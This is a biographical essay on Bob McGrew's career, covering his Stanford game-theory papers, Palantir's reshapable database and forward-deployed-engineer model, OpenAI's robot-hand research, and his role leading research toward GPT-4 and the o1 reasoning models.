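# Bob McGrew's career, from Palantir engineer to OpenAI chief research officer

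## Stanford, PayPal and Palantir, to 2016

Bob McGrew is a software engineer and research manager who held senior posts at Palantir and OpenAI. Palantir sells software that intelligence agencies, armed forces and businesses use to search and connect their data. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people can do. McGrew became OpenAI's chief research officer and announced his departure in September 2024. Much of the research under him concerned language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, and reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error training that makes rewarded actions more likely. His career matters mostly because of the position he held during this work. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, in its podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have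 Already Been Made*, introduced him as the former head of research who saw OpenAI go from GPT-3, an early large language model, to models that reason before they answer.

### Game theory at Stanford

McGrew's first published work was in game theory, the mathematics of how people act when the result depends on what others do. His collaborator was Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist at Stanford University. *Representation and Computation with Decision* (Shoham, 2005), a final report to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, reprints two papers that the two men wrote together in 2003 and 2004.

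The papers list McGrew at Stanford, with a computer science email address, but give no degree or job title. He published with a professor, which suggests he was a doctoral student. In the 2003 paper, he and his co-authors also credit a National Science Foundation fellowship, without saying which of them held it. This evidence doesn't establish whether he began a doctorate or finished one.

McGrew wrote the 2003 paper *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation* with Shoham and Ryan Porter. Suppose several people each hold a private fact and want to compute something that depends on all of them. Cryptographers had already built protocols for doing this without exposing anyone's input. The three asked whether selfish people would submit their true inputs. They assumed that each participant has four goals: to learn the right answer (correctness), to keep the others from learning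 it (exclusivity), to hide their own input (privacy) and to discover other people's (voyeurism). Everyone ranks the four in the same strict order, and no gain on a lower goal makes up for a loss on a higher one. A trusted centre collects the inputs and sends back the answer. A function passes their test if honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying or by disbelieving the answer while everyone else is honest.

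A small case shows how the test works. Take three people, each with a secret yes or no.

- They want to know whether the number of yeses is odd. This fails. Anyone can submit the opposite of the truth, flip the announced answer in her head, and be the only one who knows the real result.
- They want to know whether all three hold a yes. This fails too, because a person holding a no already has the answer and can lie at no cost to herself.
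- They want to know which side has the majority. Here a liar risks fooling herself, so if everyone puts correctness first, honesty holds.

If everyone cares more about privacy than about the right answer, the majority vote also fails, because a person who holds a no and hears that yes has won can tell that the other two both hold a yes. If people rank exclusivity above correctness, no function passes. McGrew and his colleagues showed that the 24 possible rankings reduce to four cases, each with an exact condition. The proofs cover only statistically independent yes-or-no inputs, which are very unlike most real secrets.

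The 2004 paper, *Using Contracts to Influence the Outcome of a Game*, is more practical. McGrew and Shoham imagined a centre that cannot change the rules of a game. It can only offer the players a contract beforehand and, if they all sign, fine anyone who breaks it. They used eBay as an illustration. Suppose a camera is worth $60 to its seller and $100 to a buyer, and they agree on $80. If both keep their word, each gains $20. But once the auction closes, the seller does better by keeping the camera and the buyer by keeping the money, whatever the other does, so no trade takes place. A $90 fine for cheating fixes this. A seller who took the money and kept the camera would lose $10, and a buyer who took the camera without paying would gain only $10, whereas each would gain $20 by keeping the deal.

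In general, the centre can bring about any outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as in that player's worst equilibrium of the original game. It can do this without monitoring the players, because they report cheating themselves. The centre pays a small amount for a true complaint and charges a small amount for a false one. Since everybody expects cheating to be reported, nobody cheats and the centre never has to act.

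McGrew and Shoham proved that the scheme guarantees a single outcome only if the centre can check afterwards what happened. If it can't, honest trade and the old standoff are both possible, with or without a contract. This condition is hard for an auction site to meet, because it can't easily tell whether a buyer who complains of an empty box is telling the truth.

McGrew probably also co-wrote a third paper from this period, with Hartline. *From optimal limited to unlimited supply auctions* (Hartline and McGrew, 2005) answered an open question by deriving the best sealed-bid auction for selling three identical items, by a worst-case measure of profit. The co-author is named as Robert McGrew, and the subject and year both fit.

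### From PayPal to Palantir

This account of McGrew's path from Stanford to Palantir comes from *Ep 66* of the podcast by Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder and friend of McGrew's. According to Lonsdale (2023), the two belonged to the Phi Psi fraternity at Stanford and interned at PayPal, the online payments company, in its early days. Palantir then hired McGrew as its second engineer. Lonsdale credits him with building and shipping the first products for the intelligence community, and says he went on to lead engineering and help run the company before joining OpenAI part-time in 2016 and full-time in 2017.

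Lonsdale was in a position to know this, but he was also introducing McGrew as a guest, in an episode whose title calls him a "Superstar Palantir Alum". The Stanford part of his account is consistent with the papers. The claim that McGrew built core software early on is well supported by Palantir patents that list him with Nathan Gettings and Stephen Cohen, two of Lonsdale's fellow co-founders. *Lessons from Bob McGrew* also describes him as an early leader at Palantir, but it is a collection of notes on his own interviews and so is hardly independent evidence. The PayPal internship and the rank of second engineer rest only on Lonsdale's account. McGrew's starting date at Palantir is unclear. He was still publishing from Stanford in 2004, and by November 2006 he was an inventor on a Palantir patent application.

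### A database that the customer can reshape

That application is the best evidence of what he was building. An ordinary database is a set of tables with columns fixed at the start, such as a table of people with their names and birth dates. To add a new kind of thing later, an administrator has to alter the tables or make new ones, which tends to disrupt the whole system. In the resulting patent, *Creating data in a data store using a dynamic ontology*, Jain, McGrew and Gettings (2011) argued that this rigidity suits intelligence analysis badly because the data an agency collects keeps changing.

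Their solution was to let users edit the structure itself. "Ontology" here means the list of the kinds of thing a database can hold and the facts it can record about each. In the patent's example, a user who wants to start tracking vehicles presses a button to add an object type, picks a base type ("Entity", which covers any person, place or thing), chooses an icon and types the name "Vehicle". She can then define properties in much the same way, and change any of it later.

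Most of the patent is about how to get messy files into this structure, which is the harder part. Each property has one or more parsers, which are small rules for reading text such as a column of names in a spreadsheet.

1. The user tells the system that each row describes a person and that the column holds names.
2. The system reads the first entry, "Smith, Jane", and tries the parsers for names one after another. One of them expects a last name, a comma and a first name. It matches, so "Smith" goes into the last-name slot and "Jane" into the first-name slot.
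3. The next file has "Smith Jane" with no comma, and that parser fails. The user writes a second parser for the new pattern, and from then on both formats end up in the same two slots.
4. A validator can check the result before the system stores it. For a US state, for instance, it can insist on one of the official two-letter codes.
5. If no parser matches, the system raises an error or drops the property. Otherwise it creates the person, attaches the properties and saves the whole object.

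An analyst with files from a dozen sources can't search them together until "Smith, Jane" and "Smith Jane" lead to the same record.

Jain and colleagues' 2011 patent doesn't divide the credit among its three inventors, and a patent describes what a company wanted to protect, which may differ from what it shipped. Patent Leaderboard's *Robert J. McGrew* lists three Palantir patents from 2020 alone that name him. One has the same title and inventors as the 2011 patent, and the other two concern resolving information about database entities and giving users their own views of data. He had been at OpenAI for years by then, but patents often issue long after the work behind them.

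### The forward deployed engineer

Someone has to adapt flexible software to each customer, and Palantir's way of doing that became its most imitated idea. A forward deployed engineer works at the customer's site and builds what the customer needs on top of the company's product. McGrew explained the model in a September 2025 talk at Y Combinator, an investor in young start-ups. The account below is his, given as an insider many years after the events.

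According to Y Combinator's *The FDE Playbook for AI Startups with Bob McGrew* (2025), Palantir was writing software for intelligence agencies that could tell it very little about their work. Its engineers therefore built a demonstration, showed it to the agencies, and revised it based on the reaction. They learned that each agency's needs were slightly different. A single finished product would have suited none of them, so Palantir built a flexible platform and sent engineers to adapt it at each site.

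At first Palantir saw sending engineers to customers as a chore. Software firms like to write a program once and sell it many times, and doing this for every customer adds to the cost of each sale. McGrew credits the change of mind to Shyam Sankar, another early employee, who saw that the engineers on site were also the company's best way to find out what to build.

Two teams did the work. Analysts on the Echo team sat with the customer, managed the relationship and worked out which problems were worth solving. For this team, McGrew wanted rebels from the customer's own field who already thought the existing way of doing things was broken. Software engineers on the Delta team built and installed the solutions. For that team, he wanted fast prototypers who didn't mind throwing code away rather than perfectionists.

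He called what they built for one customer a gravel road. It only had to get that customer to the destination. Engineers at headquarters then had to turn it into a paved highway that later customers could also use, and the whole effort could fail at this step. Peregian Digital Hub's *The FDE Model* (2026), a summary of the talk, uses Palantir's ontology as the example: if it is specialised too closely for one customer, the product is worthless at the next site. Suppose one agency wants to load vehicle registrations and another wants to load shipping manifests. A screen made only for vehicles is no use to the second agency, but an editor in which each can define its own object types serves both. The 2006 patent application describes an editor of that kind.

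Demonstrations also made the team justify each feature by explaining how it would help an analyst to, for example, stop a terrorist plot. If they couldn't, the feature was probably unnecessary.

McGrew distinguishes this model from consulting, according to Y Combinator. He says a consultancy delivers a service and moves on, while a forward deployed team feeds what it learns back into a product, so each new job takes less custom work than it otherwise would. He accepts that the model is "doing things that don't scale at scale", and proposes judging it by whether the engineers on site increasingly choose the company's own product over one-off code. Because the company charges for solving the problem, it bears much of the early risk, but its contracts should grow as it earns trust and takes on bigger problems.

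This is a fair answer, but it only describes a company that goes on to turn its custom work into a general product. In its first year with a customer, such a company looks exactly like one that never will. McGrew warned that without discipline the model becomes plain consulting, and he advised start-ups against trying it unless nothing else would work in their market.

Many AI start-ups have decided that they need engineers working on site with customers. They sell agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and McGrew said in Y Combinator's recording that "there is no incumbent product" to copy or improve on. Nobody yet knows quite what companies want from agents, much as nobody outside the intelligence agencies knew what their analysts wanted. He added that AI was improving faster than businesses could put it to use, leaving a gap for on-site engineers to fill. *Forward Deployed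 Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, a letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes building and tuning agents for a client as typical work in the new version of the job.

More than twenty Y Combinator start-ups were hiring forward deployed engineers, according to Peregian Digital Hub, compared with almost none three years earlier. Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026), citing Indeed data reported by Business Insider, put job postings at 643 in April 2025 and 5,330 a year later. By May 2026, Orosz (2026) described massive demand at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. He also thought the latest version of the role looked like a consultant's. Job postings can't settle that argument, because they measure how widely companies have adopted the title, not how many have a product team that turns the engineers'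 work for individual customers into a general product.

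## Robotics research at OpenAI, 2016 to 2020

### A robot that played checkers

McGrew left Palantir in 2015 wanting to start his own company. He thought robotics would be the first real business to come out of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. To learn the subject, he talked his way into a friend's non-profit, where he worked without a badge and taught a robot to play checkers from camera images. He described this period in an interview with Garry Tan of Y Combinator (Ochtarcus' transcript, *How To Build The AGI Future*).

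By 2016 the robot could pick up a checkers piece and put it down elsewhere on the board. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that it was "very fun and super cool" and a long way from anything he could sell. He didn't say why, but his remarks about what has changed since suggest the reasons. In 2016 nobody could tell a robot what to do in words, and machine vision was much weaker. A robot that had learned checkers was therefore hardly any closer to packing a box, and a company would have had to pay for a new research project for each new task.

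McGrew dropped the idea and went to OpenAI, part-time in 2016 and full-time in 2017 by Lonsdale's dates. He hadn't planned to join a research lab. According to Ochtarcus, he went because its people were very smart and had big ambitions, and because he could become an expert in deep learning and work out later how to use it. He already knew how to manage engineers. The early plan was to reach AGI by doing a lot of research and writing many papers. McGrew says that he and the other start-up people, including Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, knew this was a bad theory and found it a little academic, but it was what they could do at the time.

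### Learning from a missed shot

McGrew is an author of three of those papers, all on robotics. The first, *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), addresses a basic weakness of reinforcement learning. A program that is rewarded only for full success has nothing to learn from if it never succeeds by luck. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. An ordinary algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss, although the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The paper's method stores each failed attempt a second time, with the goal changed to something the attempt did achieve.

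The simplest test in "Hindsight Experience Replay," a 2017 paper McGrew co-wrote, used a row of zeros and ones. The program flips one digit at a time and loses a point for every step that doesn't produce a target row. For example, if the row starts at 0000 and the target is 1111, the program might flip the first digit, then the third, and run out of time at 1010.

| Step | Row after the step | Score if the goal is 1111 | Score if the goal is 1010 |
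|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1010 | −1 | 0 |

Both steps look equally bad under the original goal, but when the goal is changed to 1010, they count as a success, and the program can identify which move completed it. The change is legitimate because the goal doesn't alter the effect of a move. Flipping the third digit turns 1000 into 1010 whatever the goal is. The network also receives the goal as an input, so what it learns about reaching 1010 helps it reach other rows, including ones it has never encountered. The ordinary algorithm handled rows of up to 13 digits, but with relabelling it handled rows of 50, of which there are more than a quadrillion.

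The team then tested a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The ordinary algorithm failed at all three. With relabelling, it did all three almost perfectly, though for sliding it had to replay each attempt with several of the puck's later positions as goals. The usual remedy, partial credit for getting closer, didn't work at all in the simple forms they tried. In some runs the arm learned to leave the box alone, because moving it the wrong way lowered its score.

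On a real arm, the lifting program succeeded in two of five trials. It had trained with the box's exact position, but the real camera's estimates of that position were slightly off. The team added random errors of about a centimetre to the simulation, retrained the program, and got five out of five. Five trials is a small sample, but the next paper applied the same fix on a much larger scale.

McGrew is seventh of the ten authors. His role isn't given on the title page, which lists roles only for Pieter Abbeel and Wojciech Zaremba, as joint advisers.

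### Training a hand in thousands of slightly wrong worlds

The second paper, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), moved from an arm with a two-fingered gripper to the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 joints. The hand had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was so hard to control. In each trial, the hand had to turn a block on its palm to a given orientation, then to another. The trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds over a turn or completed 50 turns in a row.

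Reinforcement learning needs millions of attempts, far too many for a fragile machine, so the team trained its controller entirely in simulation. But the simulation was inaccurate in many ways. For example, tendons pull the real hand's fingers, while the simulation applied force directly at the joints. A controller that relies on these inaccuracies fails on the real hand.

Domain randomisation gets round this by training the controller in many simulations, each inaccurate in a different way. Before each attempt, the computer chose new physical properties at random. Friction ranged from 30% below to 30% above the standard value, and the block's weight from half to one and a half times normal. The team also varied gravity, delayed the commands, gave the block small random pushes, and changed the colours, lighting and camera angles. A controller that works under all these variations has a good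 chance of working on the real hand, which is in effect one more variation.

The controller also had a memory, which let it infer the properties of its environment during an attempt. After it had handled a block for five seconds, the contents of its memory could be used to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

Learning the task took about 3 years of simulated practice in a single fixed simulation, or an hour and a half on OpenAI's computers. Reaching the same level with full randomisation took about 100 years of simulated practice, or 50 hours on the same computers.

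The real hand then made a median of 13 consecutive successful rotations over ten trials. Without randomisation the median was zero, and with randomisation but no memory it was 3.5. These comparisons are strong because each removed one ingredient and performance fell sharply. Results varied widely between trials, from one rotation to the limit of 50. The hand did worse with an eight-sided prism (a median of 5) and never managed more than a few rotations with a ball. It also kept breaking, and each repair changed it slightly.

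The paper lists its 16 authors alphabetically, so McGrew's position in the list is no guide to his share of the work.

### The Rubik's Cube

When the team later put the same block-turning controller back on the repaired hand, its median fell from 13 rotations to 2, presumably because both the hand and the simulation had changed. The manually tuned ranges for friction, weight and other properties no longer fitted. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) replaced this tuning with a procedure they called automatic domain randomisation.

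1. Training starts in a single simulated world, using values measured on the real hand.
2. The computer picks one property, such as friction, and sets it to the edge of its current range. It draws the other properties at random.
3. It averages the controller's results over many such tests. If the average is above an upper threshold, it widens the range by one step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it narrows the range.
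4. It repeats this for every property for as long as training lasts, so the simulations get harder only as the controller gets better.

By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (Earth's is 9.8), and the cube's width ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

The team tested the method on the old block task by training two controllers for two weeks each, differing only in how the ranges were set. On the real hand, the controller with hand-set ranges achieved a median of one rotation, and the one with automatic ranges achieved 11.5. A controller that trained for much longer reached 42. In simulation, controllers trained with wide ranges from the start learned more slowly than those whose ranges increased gradually.

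Training for the cube ran for months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and added up to about 13,000 years of simulated practice. In the final test, the hand started with a solved cube and had to perform one fixed scramble of 26 quarter-turns, which is as hard as solving a cube that needs the same number. It also had to flip the cube 17 times, because it turned only the top face. Each version of the system had ten trials.

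| Training | How the system read the faces' angles | Completed half the scramble | Completed all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors inside the cube | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months (best controller) | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
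| The same controller | Cameras | 20% | 0% |

The best system would solve a cube that needs 15 quarter-turns about 60% of the time, and one that needs 26 about 20% of the time. The 20% figure means two successes in ten trials.

Akkaya and colleagues disclosed the facts behind the three obvious objections to calling this "solving" a Rubik's Cube, and also gave OpenAI's side.

An existing program called the Kociemba solver, not the neural network, worked out the solution, and the hand carried out the moves. The team responded that computing a solution is easy and that the real problem was "sensing and control". This describes the research fairly, but readers could easily take the title to mean that the AI had learned to solve the puzzle.

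The hand's success rate was low. The team pointed out that 26 quarter-turns is the worst case and that almost every cube needs fewer. VentureBeat later conceded in *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* that a rate of 20% to 60% "might not seem especially impressive", but considered the hand's ability to recover from trouble notable.

The most serious objection concerns the cube itself. The best results came from a cube containing electronic sensors and a Bluetooth transmitter, which reported the angle of each face. The team used it to test the controller without errors from the vision system. When only cameras tracked the cube, the hand never finished the full scramble, even with a corner cut out of each centre sticker. A motion-capture system tracked the fingertips throughout. The team believed that an ordinary cube and ordinary cameras would eventually be enough, but didn't demonstrate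 this.

There is better evidence that the controller could adapt. In 10,000 simulated trials, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which averaged 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through, it slowed down again and then recovered. They also put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together and prodded it with a plush giraffe. The hand still managed several moves each time, though they didn't measure how well it performed.

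OpenAI asked others to cite this paper under the company's name, but the paper lists individual contributions. McGrew is one of six people who "led aspects of this project and set research directions", while Zaremba led the team. McGrew is not listed among those who developed the randomisation method, built the hardware, ran the training or wrote the text. By 2019, then, he was helping to direct the robotics work rather than building the system himself.

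### The end of the team

OpenAI gave up robotics a year after its Rubik's Cube work. Zaremba mentioned this almost in passing on a Weights & Biases podcast, *What could make AI conscious?*, and described the decision as his own. Oitzman (2021) covered his remarks in July 2021 in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*. OpenAI then told VentureBeat that it had made the decision "last October", meaning October 2020.

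The main reason was a lack of data. Zaremba said the team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning on data it generated itself. He had since come to believe in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of existing data. He thought it made a model's intelligence about 100 times cheaper. There was plenty of text to pre-train on, but nothing similar for robots. Video might have helped, but it needed far more computing power. OpenAI's spokesperson added that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements supply the reward, was bringing faster progress. Zaremba still believed in the team's approach and said a robotics company would probably have carried on.

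VentureBeat's *OpenAI's pivot from robotics acknowledges the power of simulation* (2021) quoted Julian Togelius, an AI researcher outside OpenAI, who argued that robots are "not a reasonable way to do reinforcement learning" and that the future belongs to simulations. OpenAI had trained its robotic hand entirely in simulation, so his point applies better to the testing, where the team could run only ten trials per controller.

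### Robotics then and now

In the Sequoia Capital interview, McGrew said OpenAI had never pursued robotics for commercial reasons. He called the work "a demonstration of the power of machine learning" and said some of its ideas later went into large language models. A second transcript, *OpenAI's former Head of Research, Bob McGrew* (2025), dates the interview to 17 June 2025.

He was more specific with Tan. According to Ochtarcus, the idea behind the hand was that a system trained in complicated enough surroundings would learn something more general than its narrow task. Another project, a program that played the video game Dota 2, had convinced OpenAI that feeding huge amounts of experience into a neural network works. McGrew says the company applied both lessons, scale and variety, to its language models from GPT-2 onwards. His account has some support, since the hand and the Dota program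 used the same training software, and Zaremba also said that robotics had given other projects many insights. But both men are judging their own work, and neither described a particular technique from the hand that was later used in a language model.

McGrew told Sequoia Capital that his team "spent years solving one specific problem", while a company like Physical Intelligence can now spend months on a whole range of them, such as folding laundry and packing egg crates. He credits language models, which let people describe a task to a robot easily, and much better vision systems. The newer robots can do a wider range of tasks but aren't necessarily more dexterous, since folding a shirt doesn't require a robot to turn the face of a cube with the fingers of one hand. He also told Tan that robotics companies were where language-model companies had been five years earlier, and predicted a "ChatGPT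 moment" for robots within the next five years.

Researchers have continued to use the method behind the Rubik's Cube result. *Isaac Gym* (2021) reproduced OpenAI's block-turning experiments in a simulator that runs on graphics processors. *AnyViewDex* (September 2026) used automatic domain randomisation, with 50 levels of difficulty, to train one of its robot-hand controllers. Its other tasks included lifting a cube off a table, pressing a button and putting a cube in a box. These are much simpler than turning the faces of a Rubik's Cube, but the aim was to build controllers that work from ordinary camera images taken from any viewpoint. Getting a robot hand to do simple things reliably outside a carefully calibrated cage is still a research problem.

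## Running research at OpenAI and leaving, 2020 to 2024

OpenAI closed its robotics team as part of a larger decision to concentrate on language models. In December 2024, on a podcast run by the investment firm Redpoint, McGrew called the decision critical and painful, according to Wallstreetcn's *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist* (2024), a machine-translated transcript. The games team closed too, and people had to change what they worked on. The decision followed from the lesson about scale that OpenAI had drawn from its Dota 2 program.

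### His titles

McGrew joined OpenAI in January 2017, according to his farewell note, which Neowin's *OpenAI leadership shakeup* reprints. Lonsdale called him vice president of research on 18 August 2023, and a colleague later used the same title in a story on OpenAI's forum. By 25 September 2024 he was chief research officer, so he got that title sometime in those thirteen months. The exact date is unclear, and so is the year he became vice president.

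Several sources misstate McGrew's title or how long he held it. Redpoint's host introduced him as chief research officer for six and a half years, and TubeGraph, an automated summary of the episode, repeats the mistake. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had worked there for that long, so the host may have confused the two. Sequoia Capital calls McGrew chief technology officer in its written summary. Wallstreetcn calls him chief scientist in its headline, but that post was held first by Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and then by Jakub Pachocki.

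### The plan after GPT-3

McGrew dates OpenAI's research plan to early 2020, when he, Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Alec Radford were looking at the newly trained GPT-3. Radford is the researcher he credits with inventing the GPT series. Amodei later left to co-found Anthropic, a rival lab. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that "it was fairly obvious internally what the roadmap was". It had several parts:

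- OpenAI would pre-train a much larger model, which became GPT-4.
- It would teach GPT-3 to write code. This project began in January 2020, as soon as the researchers saw what the model could do.
- It would add images and other kinds of data, and eventually build a model that could operate a computer.
- It would try letting a model do more computing before it answered. Experiments began around 2020, and the work on reasoning started properly in 2021, after Anthropic's founders had left.

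McGrew told Redpoint that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more effective computing power, which is the gain from extra hardware multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. He thought an algorithm that tripled efficiency was already impressive. Even then, hardware has to supply the remaining factor of about 33, which means waiting years for new data centres.

Computer use took even longer. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that two people worked on the early project. One went to Anthropic, and the other stayed and developed Operator, OpenAI's program for controlling a web browser. When Anthropic released its own version, friends asked McGrew whether he had expected it. He replied that the two groups had worked on the idea together before the split.

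The coding project gives some outside support to McGrew's account, which might otherwise be hindsight. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model trained to write programs. Amodei is a coauthor, although he had left OpenAI by then, which fits the early starting date McGrew gives.

The people who worked on reasoning remember a messier process. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, told Sequoia Capital in a separate interview that "the actual path to get here was never clear". Years of research went into it, and much of it failed. But Brown also said that many of OpenAI's leaders were convinced that something in this direction had to work, and kept investing. McGrew's "roadmap" is believable as a list of goals, but it can't have been much of a guide to reaching them. He seems to have known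 this at the time, since he smiled and said "It's research" when the colleague in the OpenAI forum story asked him for a better view of what was coming next.

### Why a model needs a scratch pad

McGrew illustrates what GPT-3 lacked with the problem of multiplying two five-digit numbers. Most adults can do this on paper, but hardly anyone can do it on the spot. A language model without a scratch pad has the same difficulty, because it produces text one small piece at a time and does a limited amount of computing for each piece. If it has to answer at once, it must write the first digits of the product before it has worked out anything they depend on.

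Suppose the question is 23,416 × 51,302. On a scratch pad, the model can split the second number up:

| Step | Result | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 23,416 × 50,000 | 1,170,800,000 | 1,170,800,000 |
| 23,416 × 1,000 | 23,416,000 | 1,194,216,000 |
| 23,416 × 300 | 7,024,800 | 1,201,240,800 |
| 23,416 × 2 | 46,832 | 1,201,287,632 |

Each line is easy, and the model can read the earlier lines while it writes the next one. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought.

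People had already found that models did better when told to think step by step. The trouble, McGrew told Sequoia Capital, is that a model can't learn to do this very well by copying people, because they mostly publish their conclusions. The thoughts that led there stay in their heads. The model therefore "had to figure it out for itself", and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make it do so. A simple version of such training goes like this:

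1. The model gets a problem whose answer a program can check. It writes a chain of thought and then an answer.
2. It tries the same problem many times. The attempts differ because it picks its words partly at random.
3. The program marks each answer right or wrong.
4. Training adjusts the network so that the kinds of steps that led to right answers become more likely.

The method applies to text the same trial and error that OpenAI had used on the robot hand, so nobody has to write the ideal chain of thought. If checking a sum before answering raises the success rate, the model learns to check its sums.

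The method also avoided the wait for data centres. McGrew told Redpoint that o1 might spend 30 seconds or several minutes on a question GPT-4 would answer in a few seconds. A model that could make good use of about five and a half hours, instead of two seconds, would use roughly 10,000 times the computing per answer on the same machines. The hard part is keeping the reasoning coherent for that long.

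OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024. McGrew recalled to Redpoint that when work on o1 began, models could do almost none of GPQA, a test of difficult science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. He said that by the time of the release, the test was no longer interesting because most of the questions o1 still got wrong were badly worded or dull. These are his recollections rather than test scores. He also said that, by various measures, o1 represented 100 times more computing than GPT-4 and was therefore really the next generation under a different name.

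People at OpenAI wondered whether anyone would need o1-preview, since GPT-4 could already handle most of what people asked a chatbot, such as who the fourth Roman emperor was or how to heat basmati rice. Programming was the clearest use for o1-preview, and McGrew also suggested long documents that have to be coherent, such as policy briefs. The model couldn't use tools such as web search while thinking. The team had wanted that ability from the start, but it was difficult to build and didn't arrive until o3 in April 2025. By then Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek had their own reasoning models.

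### Who built what

In his introduction, Lonsdale credits McGrew with a part in everything from "building GPT models" to ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. The published credits show his role more clearly. The table draws on Chen and colleagues' author list, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI's list of o1 contributors and Altman's blog post *Jakub and Szymon*, in which he praised two of his researchers.

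| Model | McGrew's place in the credits | People named for leading the research |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Fifth from the end of the author list | Mark Chen, Jerry Tworek and four others, starred at the front |
| GPT-4 | Not among the core contributors to reinforcement learning and alignment | Pachocki and Szymon Sidor (pre-training, according to Altman); John Schulman and Barret Zoph (reinforcement learning and alignment) |
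| o1 | One of eight people under "Executive Leadership" | Tworek (overall), with Pachocki, Chen, Sidor and three others |

Altman also credits Pachocki, Sidor, Sutskever and Lukasz Kaiser with the first ideas behind the reasoning work. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document for a later version of GPT-4, lists McGrew under "Additional Leadership" with 23 others, including the chief operating officer. These credits are unsurprising for someone running a large department, but they mean it would be wrong to call him an inventor of these models.

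McGrew's favourite story about DALL-E concerns Aditya Ramesh, who wanted to prove that a neural network could be creative by getting it to draw something absent from its training data. Ramesh chose a pink panda on ice skates. About a year in, Sutskever showed McGrew the latest picture and told him it was really starting to work. McGrew saw a blur, pinkish at the top and white at the bottom. Ramesh worked on the project for 18 months to two years in all. McGrew told the story to show how stubborn good researchers are, but it also suggests that part of his own job was to keep supporting projects before their results looked convincing.

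### Managing researchers

At OpenAI, engineers and researchers had the same job title, "member of the technical staff". McGrew believes this was the idea of Greg Brockman, another co-founder, and says the title was in use before he joined. He told Sequoia Capital that at labs such as Google Brain, people with doctorates were researchers and everyone else wrote the code, so researchers felt that handling data was beneath them and understood their own systems less well. He contrasts them with Radford, who wrote his own programs to collect data and looked closely at the results. The single title also helped people without doctorates, including Radford and Ramesh, to be taken seriously.

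Credit was a harder problem. Academic researchers care a lot about who is first author and who is last, so a second talented person on a project can look like a rival. McGrew's team tried naming OpenAI as the first author, as it did on the Rubik's Cube paper. This worked for a while, but it wasn't always possible, and he doesn't think there is a general solution. When it wasn't possible, he found out what each person wanted and kept arranging the work so that they could have it.

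McGrew told Redpoint that he had in some ways designed OpenAI to be the opposite of academia. In his telling, DeepMind rebuilt the academic lab inside a company and directed it from the top, while Google Brain let scholars explore and hoped that product managers would pick up the good ideas. OpenAI ran its lab like a start-up, with plenty of freedom but one clear direction. McGrew was describing rival labs, and Google Brain's researchers would probably describe theirs differently.

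McGrew took two of his ideas about people from Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive. One is that engineers are artists, which McGrew thinks is even truer of researchers. They put up with years of failure because they want to make what they have imagined, so a manager who treats them as interchangeable will destroy what makes them useful. The other is that very gifted people have "debilitating weaknesses" that everyone around them can see and they can't. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that when such people fail badly, it's nearly always self-destruction. They avoid one frightening step that everyone else can see they should take, such as giving up a beloved project or sharing a breakthrough. A manager can sometimes talk them through it, but only if they trust that he isn't acting in his own interest. McGrew says he applies the same standard when he fires someone.

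Evidence of how well this worked comes mainly from people who liked him and so were not neutral. Zoph, who ran post-training, called him "an excellent manager" in his own farewell note. Sequoia Capital's hosts said they had heard exceptional things about him.

Murati was less fond of the period, and in September 2022 she wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management, which became public during a 2026 trial. Field quotes her in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* as describing constant pressure to "change priorities and shuffle around people and projects". She was criticizing Altman, not McGrew, but the pressure very likely affected the research department too.

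### "Refoundings" and the board crisis

McGrew describes some of the upheaval at OpenAI as repeated "refoundings", about one every 18 months to two years, each of which changed the company's purpose and the kind of people who worked there.

The first change replaced the non-profit that wrote papers with a business that could raise money, because the non-profit was running out of funds. Next came the partnership with Microsoft, which troubled some staff who could accept making money but not giving it to a giant technology company. OpenAI then began selling other companies access to its models, partly because Microsoft might not see the models' value and paying customers would demonstrate it. McGrew says these changes were all controversial inside the company and made out of necessity. The change to a for-profit company was less complete than he makes it sound. As late as September 2024, according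 to Fortune (2024), Altman was telling staff that OpenAI's complex non-profit structure would change, probably the following year.

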